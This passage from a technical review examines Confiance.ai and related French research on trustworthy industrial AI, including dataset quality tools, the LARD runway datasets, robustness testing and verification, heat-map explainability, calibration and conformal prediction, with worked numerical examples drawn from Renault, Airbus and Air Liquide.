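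Pixano, from CEA-List, is for work on individual images and videos. It provides components for building an annotation tool, including pre-trained models that speed up annotation. Engineers find suspect images with DebiAI and correct them with Pixano.

The partners tried DebiAI on WoodScape, a Valeo dataset of annotated images from four fisheye cameras. IRT SystemX reports that they detected biases, found annotation errors and exported them to the project's annotation tool. IRT SystemX's *A driving force for responsible AI to transform the industry of tomorrow* (2025) also reports trials on cases from Thales and Safran and describes the tool's effectiveness as proven. That is too strong, because neither account gives the number of errors found or any model's performance before and after the corrections. Antoine Leblanc, a manufacturing expert at Renault, liked the two tools because they are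 accessible and fit into several work environments. He also thought companies had to decide who identifies, owns and manages their data long before they turned to machine learning.

Another library from the programme, DQM (Data Quality Metrics), gives numerical scores for properties such as representativeness, diversity and coverage. It comes closest to making the requirements in the table computable, and IRT SystemX reports that Naval Group and Valeo have integrated it into their own methods. Mangeant also lists MOODD, a tool for measuring how much a model degrades under a given ODD condition.

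All of these tools depend on what somebody thought to record. If no field in the dataset describes oil on the metal, no chart or score can show that oily welds are missing.

### Filling the gaps

When engineers know that a condition is missing from the data, the simplest remedy is to photograph it, but rare conditions may take years to occur. Two of the programme's cases used other methods: Thales added synthetic images to the training data for its aerial-image detector, while Air Liquide altered the images fed to its bottle counter without changing the counter itself.

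IRT SystemX publishes no figure for what Thales gained. In a paper on synthetic data in defence, Thales (2026) concludes that widespread operational use will remain limited until there is a rigorous and generally accepted way to show that such data are good enough. A check that works for one dataset or purpose may not work for another, so Thales proposes evaluating synthetic data separately for each way of generating them and each intended use.

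Air Liquide had trained its counting model mainly on sunny daytime images, and the counts became noticeably worse at night and in bad weather. The programme cleaned the images with NeuralDE, a library with separate functions for rain, snow and darkness. IRT SystemX's *Boosting AI model performance in adverse conditions* (2025) reports that NeuralDE halved the counting error at night and went into Air Liquide's production pipeline. Few of the programme's other results have a stated use in production.

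It is unclear what the counter's reported score of more than 98% measures, because IRT SystemX called it precision in 2024 and accuracy in 2025. Precision is the share of counted bottles that are really there, so a system can have very high precision and still miss many bottles. Neither account includes the number of images the score is based on.

The library's documentation, IRT SystemX's *neural_de.transformations package*, warns that snow removal may work badly on real images because its model was trained on simulated snow. *Real-time Weather Monitoring and Desnowification through Image Purification* tested snow removal for counting gas cylinders and found that its quality varied with the intensity of the snow. Adding a small snow detector in front of the unchanged cleaning model gave 40% better performance than a strong cleaning method alone, and the whole system needed much less computing.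 This suggests that cleaning every image regardless of the weather does some harm.

Engineers have to prove different things about the two remedies. Synthetic images are used in training, before release, and a test on real images can show whether they helped. Cleaning changes the images the system relies on in service, and it adds another learned component with its own operating conditions. A model that turns night into day also has to add detail that the camera did not capture. An invented bottle does little harm in a stock count, but the same technique could smooth away a crack in a photograph of a weld, so Air Liquide's success is a weak reason to use it on Renault's line.

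### Runways for automatic landing

Real images are scarcest in aviation, where engineers struggle to obtain pictures from landing aircraft with a record of the aircraft's position. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection) is an open dataset meant to fill that gap. It is for training models to find the runway in the view from an aircraft's nose, so that a system can work out where the aircraft is.

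LARD came from DEEL (Dependable Explainable Learning), not Confiance.ai. DEEL is a French and Québécois research project that started in September 2018, more than two years before Confiance.ai. IRT Saint Exupéry's *DEEL project* lists LARD as DEEL's dataset, and the acknowledgements in the original paper, *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025), mention DEEL, the Toulouse AI institute ANITI and a project called PHYDIAS 2. DEEL and Confiance.ai are easy to confuse because researchers from IRT Saint Exupéry and Airbus helped build LARD, and both organisations were founding members of Confiance.ai. LARD is still the clearest public example of how to go from an ODD to a dataset.

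Ducoffe and colleagues first defined a "generic landing approach cone" by giving a range to each of six quantities. Three describe the aircraft's position: its distance from the aiming point on the runway (0.08 to 3 nautical miles), its angle to the side (up to 4° either way) and its angle of descent (2.2° to 3.8°). The other three describe its attitude, meaning how far it pitches, rolls and turns away from the runway's direction. They then produced the images in four steps.

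1. Someone records the geographic coordinates of a runway's four corners, once.
2. A script picks camera positions and attitudes for the approach and writes them to a scenario file.
3. Google Earth Studio, a tool that renders views from satellite imagery, produces an image for each position.
4. Another script converts the corners' coordinates into positions relative to the camera, and then into pixels, using the image size and the field of view. The four pixel positions are the label.

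After the first step, labeling each further image of that runway takes almost no work. The training set has 14,433 images of 32 runways. About 2,200 synthetic test images show 79 other runways, so that a model cannot do well by remembering places. Real images took much more work. The researchers took frames from videos of landings, with permission, and marked the corners by hand, which produced only 103 images at first. DEEL now lists more than 1,800.

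The choice of tool also changed the ODD. Google Earth Studio could not render bad weather or realistic night scenes. Cappi and colleagues, who used LARD as their worked example, did not consider this critical and restricted the system's ODD to clear daylight. This followed the procedure, since the restriction is written down and the system's engineers can object to it. But the restriction came from a limitation of the software, and aircraft will still meet rain and darkness. A fair-weather system could still be useful. Ducoffe and colleagues note that airports use the existing automatic landing equipment only in bad weather, because using it reduces the number of landings per hour, and that most accidents to non-commercial aircraft happen while landing in good weather.

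A second problem is that many of the training images fall outside the stated limits. Cappi and colleagues had plotted the training positions and found that they spanned the whole cone. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, checked whether the images stayed inside it and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images they used did, about 64%. The likely cause is that the script picked positions by adding unbounded random noise to the centre of each range. Dario and colleagues removed the images outside the cone before training their own model. They could check only the geometry, because LARD's metadata contain an estimated time of day but nothing on weather or lighting.

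The hardest question is whether synthetic runways are enough like real ones. Cappi and colleagues recognise that their first requirement, source suitability, calls for evidence on this point, but they leave it for future work. They compare the simple geometry of the two kinds of image and find, for instance, that runways sit slightly lower and further right in the real images, apparently because of the cameras' positions in the cockpits.

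### LARD 2.0

*LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the dataset to deal with several of these problems. The first version covered only airports with a single runway, although airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial traffic. The new one covers 260 of the world's busiest airports, with about 110,000 images from Google Earth Studio, Bing Maps, ArcGIS, and the flight simulators X-Plane and Flight Simulator.

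The researchers also revised the approach cone, tightening some limits and loosening others, though they describe the change as tightening. The sideways angle shrank to 3° and the approach now ends 280 metres before the runway, but the permitted range of descent angles more than doubled, and the limits on pitch and on turning away from the runway widened.

The same coordinates fall on slightly different spots in each of the five sources, and an error of a few metres at a runway corner makes a label useless. The researchers therefore captured an image of every runway end from directly above in each source and discarded the unclear images by hand. They trained a detector on 500 hand-labelled examples to find the striped markings at the runway's start, then used its output to compute corrected coordinates for each source.

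They then trained eleven detectors of the same type on different mixtures of sources. The one trained on all five sources did best on average. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on everything else. This illustrates the danger of synthetic data, because an engineer who had both trained and tested on X-Plane would not have noticed the problem. The five detectors trained on four sources did almost as well as the best one, even on images from the source left out of their training, which is the experiment's closest equivalent to a test on an unfamiliar camera.

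A separate experiment tested detectors at the edge of the ODD. The researchers labelled a runway "extended ODD" if the aircraft was outside the normal limits but within twice their size. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD found 4,632 of the 8,178 extended ones, while one trained on both kinds found 7,808. The second detector scored lower on the strict test, 0.63 against 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, mainly because that test counts every runway found outside the ODD as a mistake. Under a revised score that doesn't penalise such finds, the two did almost equally well. Which detector is better depends on what the aircraft should do at the boundary. If it must stop relying on the detector there, it needs another way to tell that it has crossed the limit, because a detector that keeps finding runways gives no sign of it.

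LARD 2.0 also keeps the restriction to fair weather because the researchers wanted comparable images from all five sources, and only the two flight simulators can produce cloud, rain and darkness. They plan to add weather and night scenes later. All the images in these comparisons came from the same five sources, so the gain from mixing sources has not been tested on footage from a real aircraft.

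## Testing and proving robustness

Engineers can test a component on a good dataset and still learn little about how it handles inputs close to the test examples. A weld classifier may label a photograph correctly, then change its answer when every pixel changes by an amount no inspector could see. *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems*, a paper from the programme by Ibn Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, gives an example from computer security in which an attacker slightly alters malicious network traffic and the classifier that should block it lets it through.

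### A definition with a distance in it

Write f(x) for the class that a network assigns to the input x. The network is locally robust at x, for a distance λ (lambda), if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ within distance λ of x. For images, engineers usually scale each pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and measure the distance in one of two ways:

- The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)².
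- The l-infinity norm is the largest change in any single pixel, max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|.

The choice between the l2 and l-infinity norms can greatly affect the measured size of a change. In a greyscale photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 in both norms. Brightening every pixel by one grey level out of 255 is a change of 0.88 in l2 but only 0.004 in l-infinity. The l-infinity norm suits faint noise spread over the whole image. Neither norm suits a speck of dirt on the lens, which changes a few pixels a lot.

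If a model outputs a number, robustness means that the number stays within a tolerance when the inputs change slightly. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) applies this to surrogate models, which are networks that replace slow physical simulations. It lets the inputs vary by up to 5% and requires each output to stay between a lower and an upper limit.

The definition requires only that the network's output stay the same under small perturbations, not that it be correct. A classifier that marks a cracked weld OK, and still does so under every small perturbation, is robust for that photograph, so a robustness score needs an accuracy score beside it.

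The programme used three criteria to score a whole test set using the definition. Suppose five photographs have largest safe distances of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 (invented numbers).

| Criterion | Result for the five photographs |
|---|---|
| Share of samples that are robust at a given λ | 80% at λ = 0.02 |
| Largest λ at which all samples are robust | 0.01 |
| Mean of the largest λ for each sample | 0.04 |

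The second criterion depends only on the worst photograph, so one odd image can make a good model score badly. With the mean, a few very stable images can hide a fragile one. The first criterion is probably the most useful for a critical system, provided the engineers take λ from a requirement rather than choose it after seeing the results.

Engineers can rarely compute the largest safe distance exactly. If a test finds a perturbation of 0.03 that changes the network's answer, the largest safe distance is below 0.03. If a proof succeeds at 0.01, that distance is at least 0.01. Engineers need both tests and proofs to know how fragile a network is.

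Terminology varies between documents. In their paper on trustworthiness assessment, Awadid and colleagues call local robustness "stability" and use "robustness" only for abnormal inputs and conditions. CEA's figures below are stability figures in roughly that sense.

### Tests before proofs

Running perturbation tests before formal verification saves resources. It also makes sense because a single counterexample refutes a claim of robustness, while a proof has to cover every input in the set. ANITI (2026) notes in its training material that counterexamples are easier to find than proofs.

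An adversarial attack deliberately searches for the worst perturbation, which makes it better at finding failures than random noise. In a white-box attack, the engineers have the network's parameters, so they can calculate how each pixel affects the score of the current answer and nudge every pixel in the direction that lowers it. Projected gradient descent repeats this in small steps, and after each step pulls the image back within distance λ of the original.

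In a black-box attack, attackers can only submit images and read the scores, so they must estimate the effect of each pixel value by raising and lowering it slightly. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, one step of the attack takes about 300,000 queries. Ibn Khedher and colleagues describe methods that reduce this number by sampling a few pixels at a time.

Their paper is inconsistent about the order. In the abstract, formal evaluation comes first, and attacks are the fallback where a proof is infeasible. In a later section, the advice is to start with attacks, since it is too early to verify a network that is already vulnerable. The later advice makes more sense and agrees with the programme's method. If a network fails an attack at λ = 0.02, it is not robust at 0.02, and trying to prove that it is would waste hours.

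If the attacks succeed, engineers can defend the model by adding noisy copies of the training images or by training on the adversarial images themselves. Ibn Khedher and colleagues also list gradient masking, which hides the information that white-box attacks use, but I would be wary of it.

Gradient masking can make a network pass gradient-based tests without making it more robust, and an attacker who needs only the network's scores may still succeed. This is a good reason to run black-box attacks as well, and then to try to prove robustness.

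Even a thorough series of attacks shows only that nobody found a counterexample. Ibn Khedher and colleagues left testing their full pipeline on industrial cases to future work, and found that methods for time series were less advanced than those for images.

### Metamorphic testing and AIMOS

An ordinary test requires the right answer for each input, which is expensive when an expert has to supply it. Metamorphic testing avoids this by checking a relation between two answers. If an engineer slightly blurs a photograph of a sound weld, the classifier should still answer OK. If an approaching aircraft appears on the right instead of the left, the recommended turn should switch sides too.

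Within the programme, CEA developed AIMOS (AI Metamorphism Observing Software), a tool for testing robustness. *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods* (Chihani, 2023) explains that engineers use the operating domain to specify a relation between inputs and the relation they expect between outputs. AIMOS then generates the test set and counts how often the model's outputs satisfy the expected relation. It doesn't need access to the model's internals, so it works on images, tables and time series.

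CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?* reports two trials. The first used photographs of rear-axle welds from Renault. The engineers generated images with varying focus and exposure, checked to what extent several models kept their answers within preset limits, and ranked the models by how stable they remained as blur increased. Renault planned to integrate AIMOS into its quality control.

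The ranking helps an engineer choose between models that are equally accurate on sharp photographs. It cannot replace the accuracy figures, since a model that answers OK to everything would rank first. The preset limits cannot have come from the weld ODD described earlier, which sets no maximum for blur.

The second trial used 45 neural networks that Airbus supplied for the drone version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system. When the angle of approach is mirrored, the networks should recommend the mirrored manoeuvre. Of the 45 networks, 42 were more than 95% stable, and the other three were 60% to 70% stable.

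In *CAISAR*, Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) break down the results of a symmetry test on 45 ACAS Xu networks by advisory. The share of identical answers ranged from 89.7% for "clear of conflict" (no manoeuvre needed) to 99.8% for a right turn. They call the sensitivity low but noticeable.

The test exposed the three weak networks without anyone having to work out the correct manoeuvres. A drone relies on whichever network covers its current situation, so a weak network is a risk even if the 45 perform well on average.

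The figures are much weaker evidence of safety for the other 42, because a network can be perfectly symmetrical and still be wrong on both sides. Even at 95% stability, a network's outputs can be inconsistent for one mirrored pair in twenty. The percentage covers all test cases, so it doesn't distinguish inconsistencies at the boundary between two acceptable manoeuvres, which do no harm, from those in close encounters, which could be fatal.

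The relation itself may also be faulty. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Domain-Validity-Gated Metamorphic Testing of Scientific ML Surrogates* that a violation is meaningful only if the relation's preconditions hold. For example, in the standard ACAS Xu set, each of the 45 networks covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time left before the aircraft reach the same altitude. Mirroring a scene that follows a left-turn advisory gives one that follows a right-turn advisory, which a different network handles. A test that compares each network only with itself would therefore raise some false alarms. Neither account specifies which comparison CEA made.

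### How a verifier bounds the output

Formal verification replaces the sample of perturbed inputs with the whole set. The engineers state a set of inputs X and a set of acceptable outputs Y, and the verifier tries to show that every input in X produces an output in Y. Computing the exact set of outputs is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU function, which means that the work can grow exponentially with the network's size. (ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.)

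Most verifiers therefore compute a larger set that certainly contains all the real outputs. If that set lies inside Y, the property holds. This technique, called abstract interpretation, comes from conventional software verification. The programme's main documented verifier of this kind is CEA's PyRAT. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes it in detail.

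A toy network, invented here, shows the steps. Its one input x, say the brightness of a photograph, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. One neuron computes ReLU(2x − 1) and a second computes ReLU(1 − 2x). The output is 0.3 minus the sum of the two, and the engineers want to prove that it is always above zero.

The simplest method, called boxes, tracks a lower and upper bound for each number in the network. Both 2x − 1 and 1 − 2x lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so after ReLU each neuron lies between 0 and 0.2. The output is then at least 0.3 − 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.1. This bound is below zero, so the verifier returns "unknown".

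The property does hold. Whenever one neuron is positive, the other is zero, so the true minimum is 0.1. Boxes lose this connection between the neurons, and there are two ways to recover it.

1. **Splitting.** For x between 0.4 and 0.5 the first neuron is always zero, so the output is at least 0.1. The same holds for the second neuron when x is between 0.5 and 0.6. Both halves pass, so the whole passes.
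2. **Zonotopes.** The verifier writes x as 0.5 + 0.1e, where e is any number from −1 to 1, and carries e through the calculation. The neurons become 0.05 + 0.1e + 0.05a and 0.05 − 0.1e + 0.05b. The new symbols a and b also run from −1 to 1, and cover the error of replacing the bent ReLU function with a straight line. When the verifier adds the neurons, e cancels. The output is 0.2 − 0.05a − 0.05b, which is at least 0.1.

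PyRAT combines these methods. It first searches for a counterexample with random tests and adversarial attacks, then computes bounds, and splits the problem if the bounds are too loose. It can split the input range, as above, or split on a neuron by treating its positive and negative cases separately. With unlimited time, splitting on neurons always determines whether a property holds for a ReLU network. But each split can double the number of cases, and a small network may have hundreds of neurons to split.

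### What the proofs have covered

Lemesle and colleagues report results on four sets of properties. The table gives the best method for each.

| Network | Inputs | Properties | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting mooring-line failure on offshore platforms | 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| LinearizeNN (public benchmark) | 4 | 60 | 58 | 2 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 186 | 138 | 47 | 1 |
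| CIFAR-100 image classifier, 2.5 million parameters | 3,072 | 100 | 32 | 12 | 56 |

PyRAT proves or disproves almost every property on networks with a handful of inputs. Splitting is essential there, since zonotopes alone proved only 4 of the 186 ACAS Xu properties. On the image classifier, which takes 32 by 32 pixel colour images, splitting the input range proved nothing extra because there are too many pixels. Splitting on neurons raised the number proved from 8 to 32. By the first of the programme's criteria, the share of robust samples for that network is between 32% and 88%, too wide a range to support a certification claim.

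The ACAS Xu properties are also more meaningful because each input is a physical quantity, so an engineer can describe a whole region of the sky and get an answer for all of it. For example, one property limits the score the network may give to "clear of conflict" when an intruder is at least about 56,000 feet away and far slower than the drone. ACAS Xu even has a full specification, a lookup table. Airbus worked with CEA on networks that use 8-bit integers to fit on-board computers, and built a hybrid system that uses a network only in the parts of its operating domain that PyRAT has verified. That seems the soundest use of verification in this work, since the system doesn't rely on the network in any region without a proof.

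For images, the programme made more progress by changing how the networks were trained. Through Confiance.ai and similar projects, CEA applied PyRAT to industrial image classifiers with inputs of 224 by 224 pixels, 49 times as many as in CIFAR-100. The engineers trained the models with a technique that uses abstract interpretation, to make the finished networks easier to verify. The models reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them locally robust to small perturbations on more than 90% of the test set. Lemesle and colleagues do not give the size of the perturbations in their summary, so the result cannot be fully judged. It does suggest that a network's training matters more than the size of its images.

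Computers also round numbers, which a mathematical proof may not account for. PyRAT can allow for this by always rounding in the pessimistic direction, but only on an ordinary processor. Large networks need graphics processors, where that guarantee doesn't hold, so the proofs for image classifiers are slightly weaker than those for ACAS Xu. Rounding affects other verifiers too. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier rules tolerated small numerical errors in counterexamples, so in principle two verifiers could give contradictory answers and both count as correct. The 2026 rules allow no tolerance when checking inputs.

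PyRAT came third of the thirteen tools in that competition, after second place in 2024. It is closed source, but CEA licenses it free for research and teaching. In 2024 it was weak on large inputs and ran out of time on about 500 more problems than the winner, α,β-CROWN. CEA's open-source platform CAISAR lets engineers write a property once and send it to several verifiers. CEA-List's *AI robustness and safety characterization software* lists three uses of CAISAR so far, on a public set of handwritten digits, ACAS Xu, and Renault's weld inspection, but gives no results for the welds.

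### Robustness by design

Engineers can also build the network so that proving its robustness takes a single subtraction. A function is K-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz. Each layer of weights has a constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change, and the constant of the whole network is at most the product of these. Ten layers that each double a change give a bound of 1,024, which is too loose to be useful. If engineers constrain the weights during training so that no layer can stretch a change, the bound is 1.

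Suppose each output score of such a network is 1-Lipschitz in the l2 norm, and for one photograph the score for OK is 0.6 above the score for KO. A perturbation smaller than 0.3 changes each score by less than 0.3, so the gap shrinks by less than 0.6 and the answer stays the same. This calculation needs no search or splitting, so the component can do it for every photograph on the production line. The true limit may well be larger than 0.3, since the calculation assumes the worst case for both scores at once.

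Networks constrained to be 1-Lipschitz are usually less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, ordinary networks exceed 95%, while 1-Lipschitz networks have typically scored between 70% and 80% without extra training data. The constraint alone doesn't explain the loss, because dividing all of an ordinary network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any answer. But this shrinks the gaps between scores by the same factor, and the guarantees depend on those gaps. Accuracy falls when engineers train for wide gaps, and because constrained networks are harder to train. The weld inspector could avoid some of the resulting errors by answering UNKNOWN whenever the gap is small.

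### Are these the right perturbations?

The main objection to all of this is that small-norm perturbations are not the changes that occur in the field. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and an l2 perturbation of 0.3, spread evenly, changes each by a fifth of a grey level. Darkening a mid-grey photograph by 20% is an l2 change of about 39, which is about 130 times the guaranteed distance. An ageing lamp on Renault's line would take the photographs far outside any such guarantee.

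Local robustness can be defended as a minimum requirement. Cameras always add some noise, and a classifier that changes its answer because of it is unfit for use, whatever its other merits. This is fair, but it means that a proof of local robustness is useful mainly for ruling out bad networks and is only weak evidence that a network is good.

A better reply is to change the set of inputs. Darkening an image by 0 to 20% alters every pixel, but the amount of darkening is a single number. A verifier can treat that number as the input and split its range, as in the toy example, and the proof then covers a condition that engineers can write into an ODD. The same method works for other changes that a simple formula can describe, but not for oil on the metal or a new type of crack. Lemesle and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, noting that nobody can yet define the set of all images that contain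 a pedestrian, and suggest that simulators or image generators may eventually help.

For images, evidence about robustness in field conditions still comes mostly from tests. The partners also used tests in the weld competition, the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge*, which measured robustness to changes such as blur and brightness.

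## Explaining outputs, estimating uncertainty and monitoring in service

Tests and proofs come before release. Once the weld-inspection system is running, the operator receives an answer for each photograph but has no list of correct answers to check it against. Engineers can show which part of the photograph led to the answer, estimate the answer's uncertainty, or substitute a safer response when the photograph is too unlike the training data. They then have to make these methods fit on the computer in the factory or aircraft.

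### What a heat map shows

A heat map colours a photograph according to how much each area contributed to an image classifier's answer. Occlusion produces one by covering one patch of the photograph at a time, rerunning the classifier and recording how far the score for the answer falls. Grad-CAM, a faster method, uses the small grids of values produced by the classifier's last convolutional layer, each of which responds to a different visual pattern. It weights each grid by its influence on the answer, adds the grids together and stretches the result over the photograph.

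The stretching makes the map look more precise than it is. For a 224 by 224 pixel image, the last grid in VGG16, a common classifier, has 14 by 14 cells. Each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a hairline crack appears as a soft blob.

On Renault's line, a heat map could show the operator where the suspected defect is in a photograph marked KO. The operator never sees photographs marked OK, so a heat map cannot help them catch a defective weld that was wrongly marked OK. Only engineers can use maps of such errors, when they study known mistakes before release.

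Elion, Tabti and Budynek (2022), in *Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Visual Defect Detection*, tried several interpretability methods on two public sets of factory images: 7,348 photographs of metal castings and 1,800 of steel strip. They trained VGG16 and a vision transformer, a network that divides the image into patches and computes how they relate to each other, and both were more than 98% accurate on both sets. One heat map suggested that a network had labelled a good casting as defective because of the lighting, which an engineer could use to decide what kind of photograph to add to the training data. But the researchers judged the maps by eye and had few errors to study, since VGG16 made about nine mistakes on the 715 castings in the test set and the transformer made three.

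*Deep Learning Model Explainability for Inspection Accuracy Improvement in the Automotive Industry* (2021), a study outside the programme, turned heat maps of weld seams into a reliability score. The score is the share of the map that is red, on the premise that a weld defect usually occupies a small zone. If a network classifies a weld as defective (KO) and the whole seam is red, the result is worth rechecking. The check needs little computation, but it works only if the red area is the part of the image that produced the result.

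### Plausible maps and faithful ones

A map is plausible if it highlights what a human inspector would look at, and faithful if it highlights what determines the network's output. Suppose a network has learned, because of a failing lamp, to classify dim photographs as KO. Although the whole image is dim, the map's strongest colour may still fall on the seam, where the edges are sharpest. The operator would then see a red seam and conclude that the network had found a flaw.

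IRT SystemX announced a trial of explainability tools on Renault's welds without giving results, so the public evidence on this problem comes from other work. In *On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (2023), Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, from CEA-List and universities in Bordeaux and Grenoble, compared metrics for the plausibility, correctness (their word for faithfulness) and stability of explanations. Stability means that similar images produce similar explanation maps. They found that the existing metrics do not always agree.

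Disagreement between explainability metrics complicates the programme's assessment of trust. Awadid and colleagues want a metric or an expected proof for every atomic attribute, including those under explainability. When metrics disagree, a team can pick the one on which its component does best, unless someone fixes the choice in advance.

The usual test of faithfulness is deletion. Software removes pixels in order, starting with the hottest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If confidence in KO drops from 0.95 to 0.30 once the hottest tenth has gone, the map marked pixels that mattered to the answer. If it stays at 0.93, the answer depended on something else. The area under the curve of confidence against the fraction of pixels removed is a score between 0 and 1, and lower is better.

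*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) applied the test to semiconductor wafer images from a set of about 173,000. A small vision transformer, explained with a method that uses its internal attention values, scored 0.211. Three other networks, explained with Grad-CAM, scored between 0.432 and 0.525, although they classified the wafers more accurately. One of them has a final grid of only two by two cells for images of this size, so its heat map consisted of four values enlarged to cover the whole wafer.

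Jia and colleagues then tried RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of the image and uses the network's outputs to work out which parts matter. It scored about 0.1 on all four networks, better than any of the methods that use the networks' internals. RISE needs many runs for every image, so the researchers use it for offline audits.

The ranking of the networks also depended on the test, reversing when the researchers blurred the deleted pixels instead of setting them to zero. A car maker therefore cannot pick a heat-map method from a published ranking. It has to run the test on its own network and photographs, and report how it removed the pixels.

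An alternative is to show the operator other photographs. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023), a survey carried out within Confiance.ai, covers methods that explain an answer with real examples from the data. For a weld marked KO, the screen might show the three most similar welds in the training set and their labels. An operator can judge this comparison without knowing anything about neural networks. One weakness is that two welds that look alike to a person may have very different internal values in the network, and vice versa.

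### Confidence and calibration

Most classifiers attach a confidence score to each answer. A model is calibrated if these scores match its success rate, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. In symbols, P(correct | confidence = p) = p for every p. If a weld classifier answers KO (defective) with 90% confidence on 1,000 photographs and only 820 show defects, it is overconfident by eight points. Engineers can correct this by rescaling the scores, using photographs they kept out of training to fit the adjustment.

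A component can be well calibrated without being useful. One that answered "OK, 98.6% confident" for every photograph in Renault's dataset would be perfectly calibrated on that dataset but would catch no defects.

Calibration can also apply to a position in an image. A vision-based landing system usually draws a box around the runway, locates the runway's corners inside the box, and then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025), also from outside the programme, deals with the second of these stages. Its models estimate the position of each corner and the uncertainty of that estimate. The researchers checked whether the uncertainty was calibrated and whether it could expose wrong outputs. The typical corner error was 0.5 to 0.8 pixels with a specialised output layer and 1.5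 to 10.6 pixels with an ordinary one. The researchers had already cropped every image around the runway, so these figures exclude any error from the first stage.

### Conformal prediction, with numbers

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any model into a range that contains the true value with a chosen probability. Suppose a company forecasts weekly gas demand and keeps nine past weeks out of the training data. The forecasts for those weeks were wrong by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 tonnes (invented numbers). The company wants ranges that contain the actual demand 80% of the time.

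1. Add one to the number of weeks and multiply by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8.
2. Take the eighth smallest error, which is 9 tonnes.
3. Put that margin on both sides of the next forecast. A forecast of 100 tonnes becomes a range from 91 to 109.

This works because the new week's error, placed among the nine old ones, is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks, so the chance that it ranks eighth or lower is eight in ten. This requires no knowledge of how the model works or how its errors are distributed. For 90% coverage, the margin would be the ninth error, 14 tonnes. For 95%, it would be the tenth, but there are only nine errors, so the company would need data from more weeks.

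The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new data is equally probable. Photographs drawn at random from one production run come close to meeting this condition. Weekly demand changes with the seasons, so it doesn't meet the condition, and last year's errors are a poor guide to next year's when a customer expands a factory.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, so a method could cover every easy case, miss many of the hard ones and still meet its target.

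### Gas deliveries at Air Liquide

Within the programme, Mendil, Mossina and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Gas Demand Forecasting With Conformal Prediction*, tested conformal prediction where its assumption fails. Air Liquide's dispatchers decide when to deliver gas to each customer. Producing too much wastes energy and product, and producing too little can leave a customer without gas. The company's existing forecasting model gave a single number with no measure of uncertainty.

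The data covered seven years of weekly deliveries in 29 series, each a combination of source, product and customer, with about 10,000 observations in total. The researchers built five datasets of increasing length and tested on the final year of each. They aimed for 90% coverage.

The ranges predicted by three models that estimate their own uncertainty contained between 81% and 85% of the true values without conformal prediction, and between 87.5% and 89.3% with it. Conformal prediction also made the ranges wider. For a set of decision trees that estimates quantiles, coverage rose from 85.0% to 89.3% and the average range grew by about a quarter. None of the methods reached 90% on average, which fits the broken assumption. They fell short by 0.7 to 2.5 points, while the standard deviation across the five datasets was about 2 to 3 points.

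One method gave every series a margin of the same width. It covered about 98% of the values for the steadiest customers and about 75% for the most variable ones, and these errors largely cancelled out in the average. The margin was too narrow for customers with erratic demand, for whom a dispatcher most needs a reliable range. Other versions scale the margin to the expected difficulty of each forecast, which brought coverage in each group closer to the target.

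Mendil and colleagues recommend using a model that estimates quantiles, then correcting its estimates with conformal prediction. According to their conference slides, Air Liquide was testing the prediction ranges in the field in August 2022. Mendil and colleagues also released *Puncc*, an open-source library that adds conformal prediction to existing models.

### Runways that must fit inside the box

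Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, applied the same library to the first stage of a landing system, using images from LARD. Several of them work at Airbus or IRT Saint Exupéry, but DEEL and ANITI, not Confiance.ai, supported the work. They point out that a detector's confidence score is often too high or too low and comes with no guarantee.

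The detector's box must contain the whole runway, because the later stages work only on the cropped image and need at least three runway corners. The usual score for detectors counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough, even if it cuts off a corner. Zouzou and colleagues therefore added a stricter score that also requires the box to contain the whole runway.

To enlarge the boxes, they measured how far each side of the predicted box fell short on calibration images, chose a margin for each side by the ranking rule, and moved each side outwards by that margin. Because any of the four sides can fall short, each gets a quarter of the permitted error. They set the target at 70%.

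| Detector | Usual score (out of 100) | Score if the box must hold the whole runway |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, unchanged | 96.9 | 0.8 |
| YOLOv5, with fixed margins | 92.7 | 56.9 |
| YOLOv6, unchanged | 98.1 | 1.3 |
| YOLOv6, with fixed margins | 95.1 | 55.8 |

The most useful finding is in the first and third rows. Two detectors with nearly perfect scores almost never produced boxes that contained the whole runway, which the next stage needed. Adding margins of roughly 7 to 12 pixels on each side fixed most of this. Between 73.9% and 77.1% of the enlarged boxes contained the runway, slightly above the target because dividing the allowed error among the four sides is cautious.

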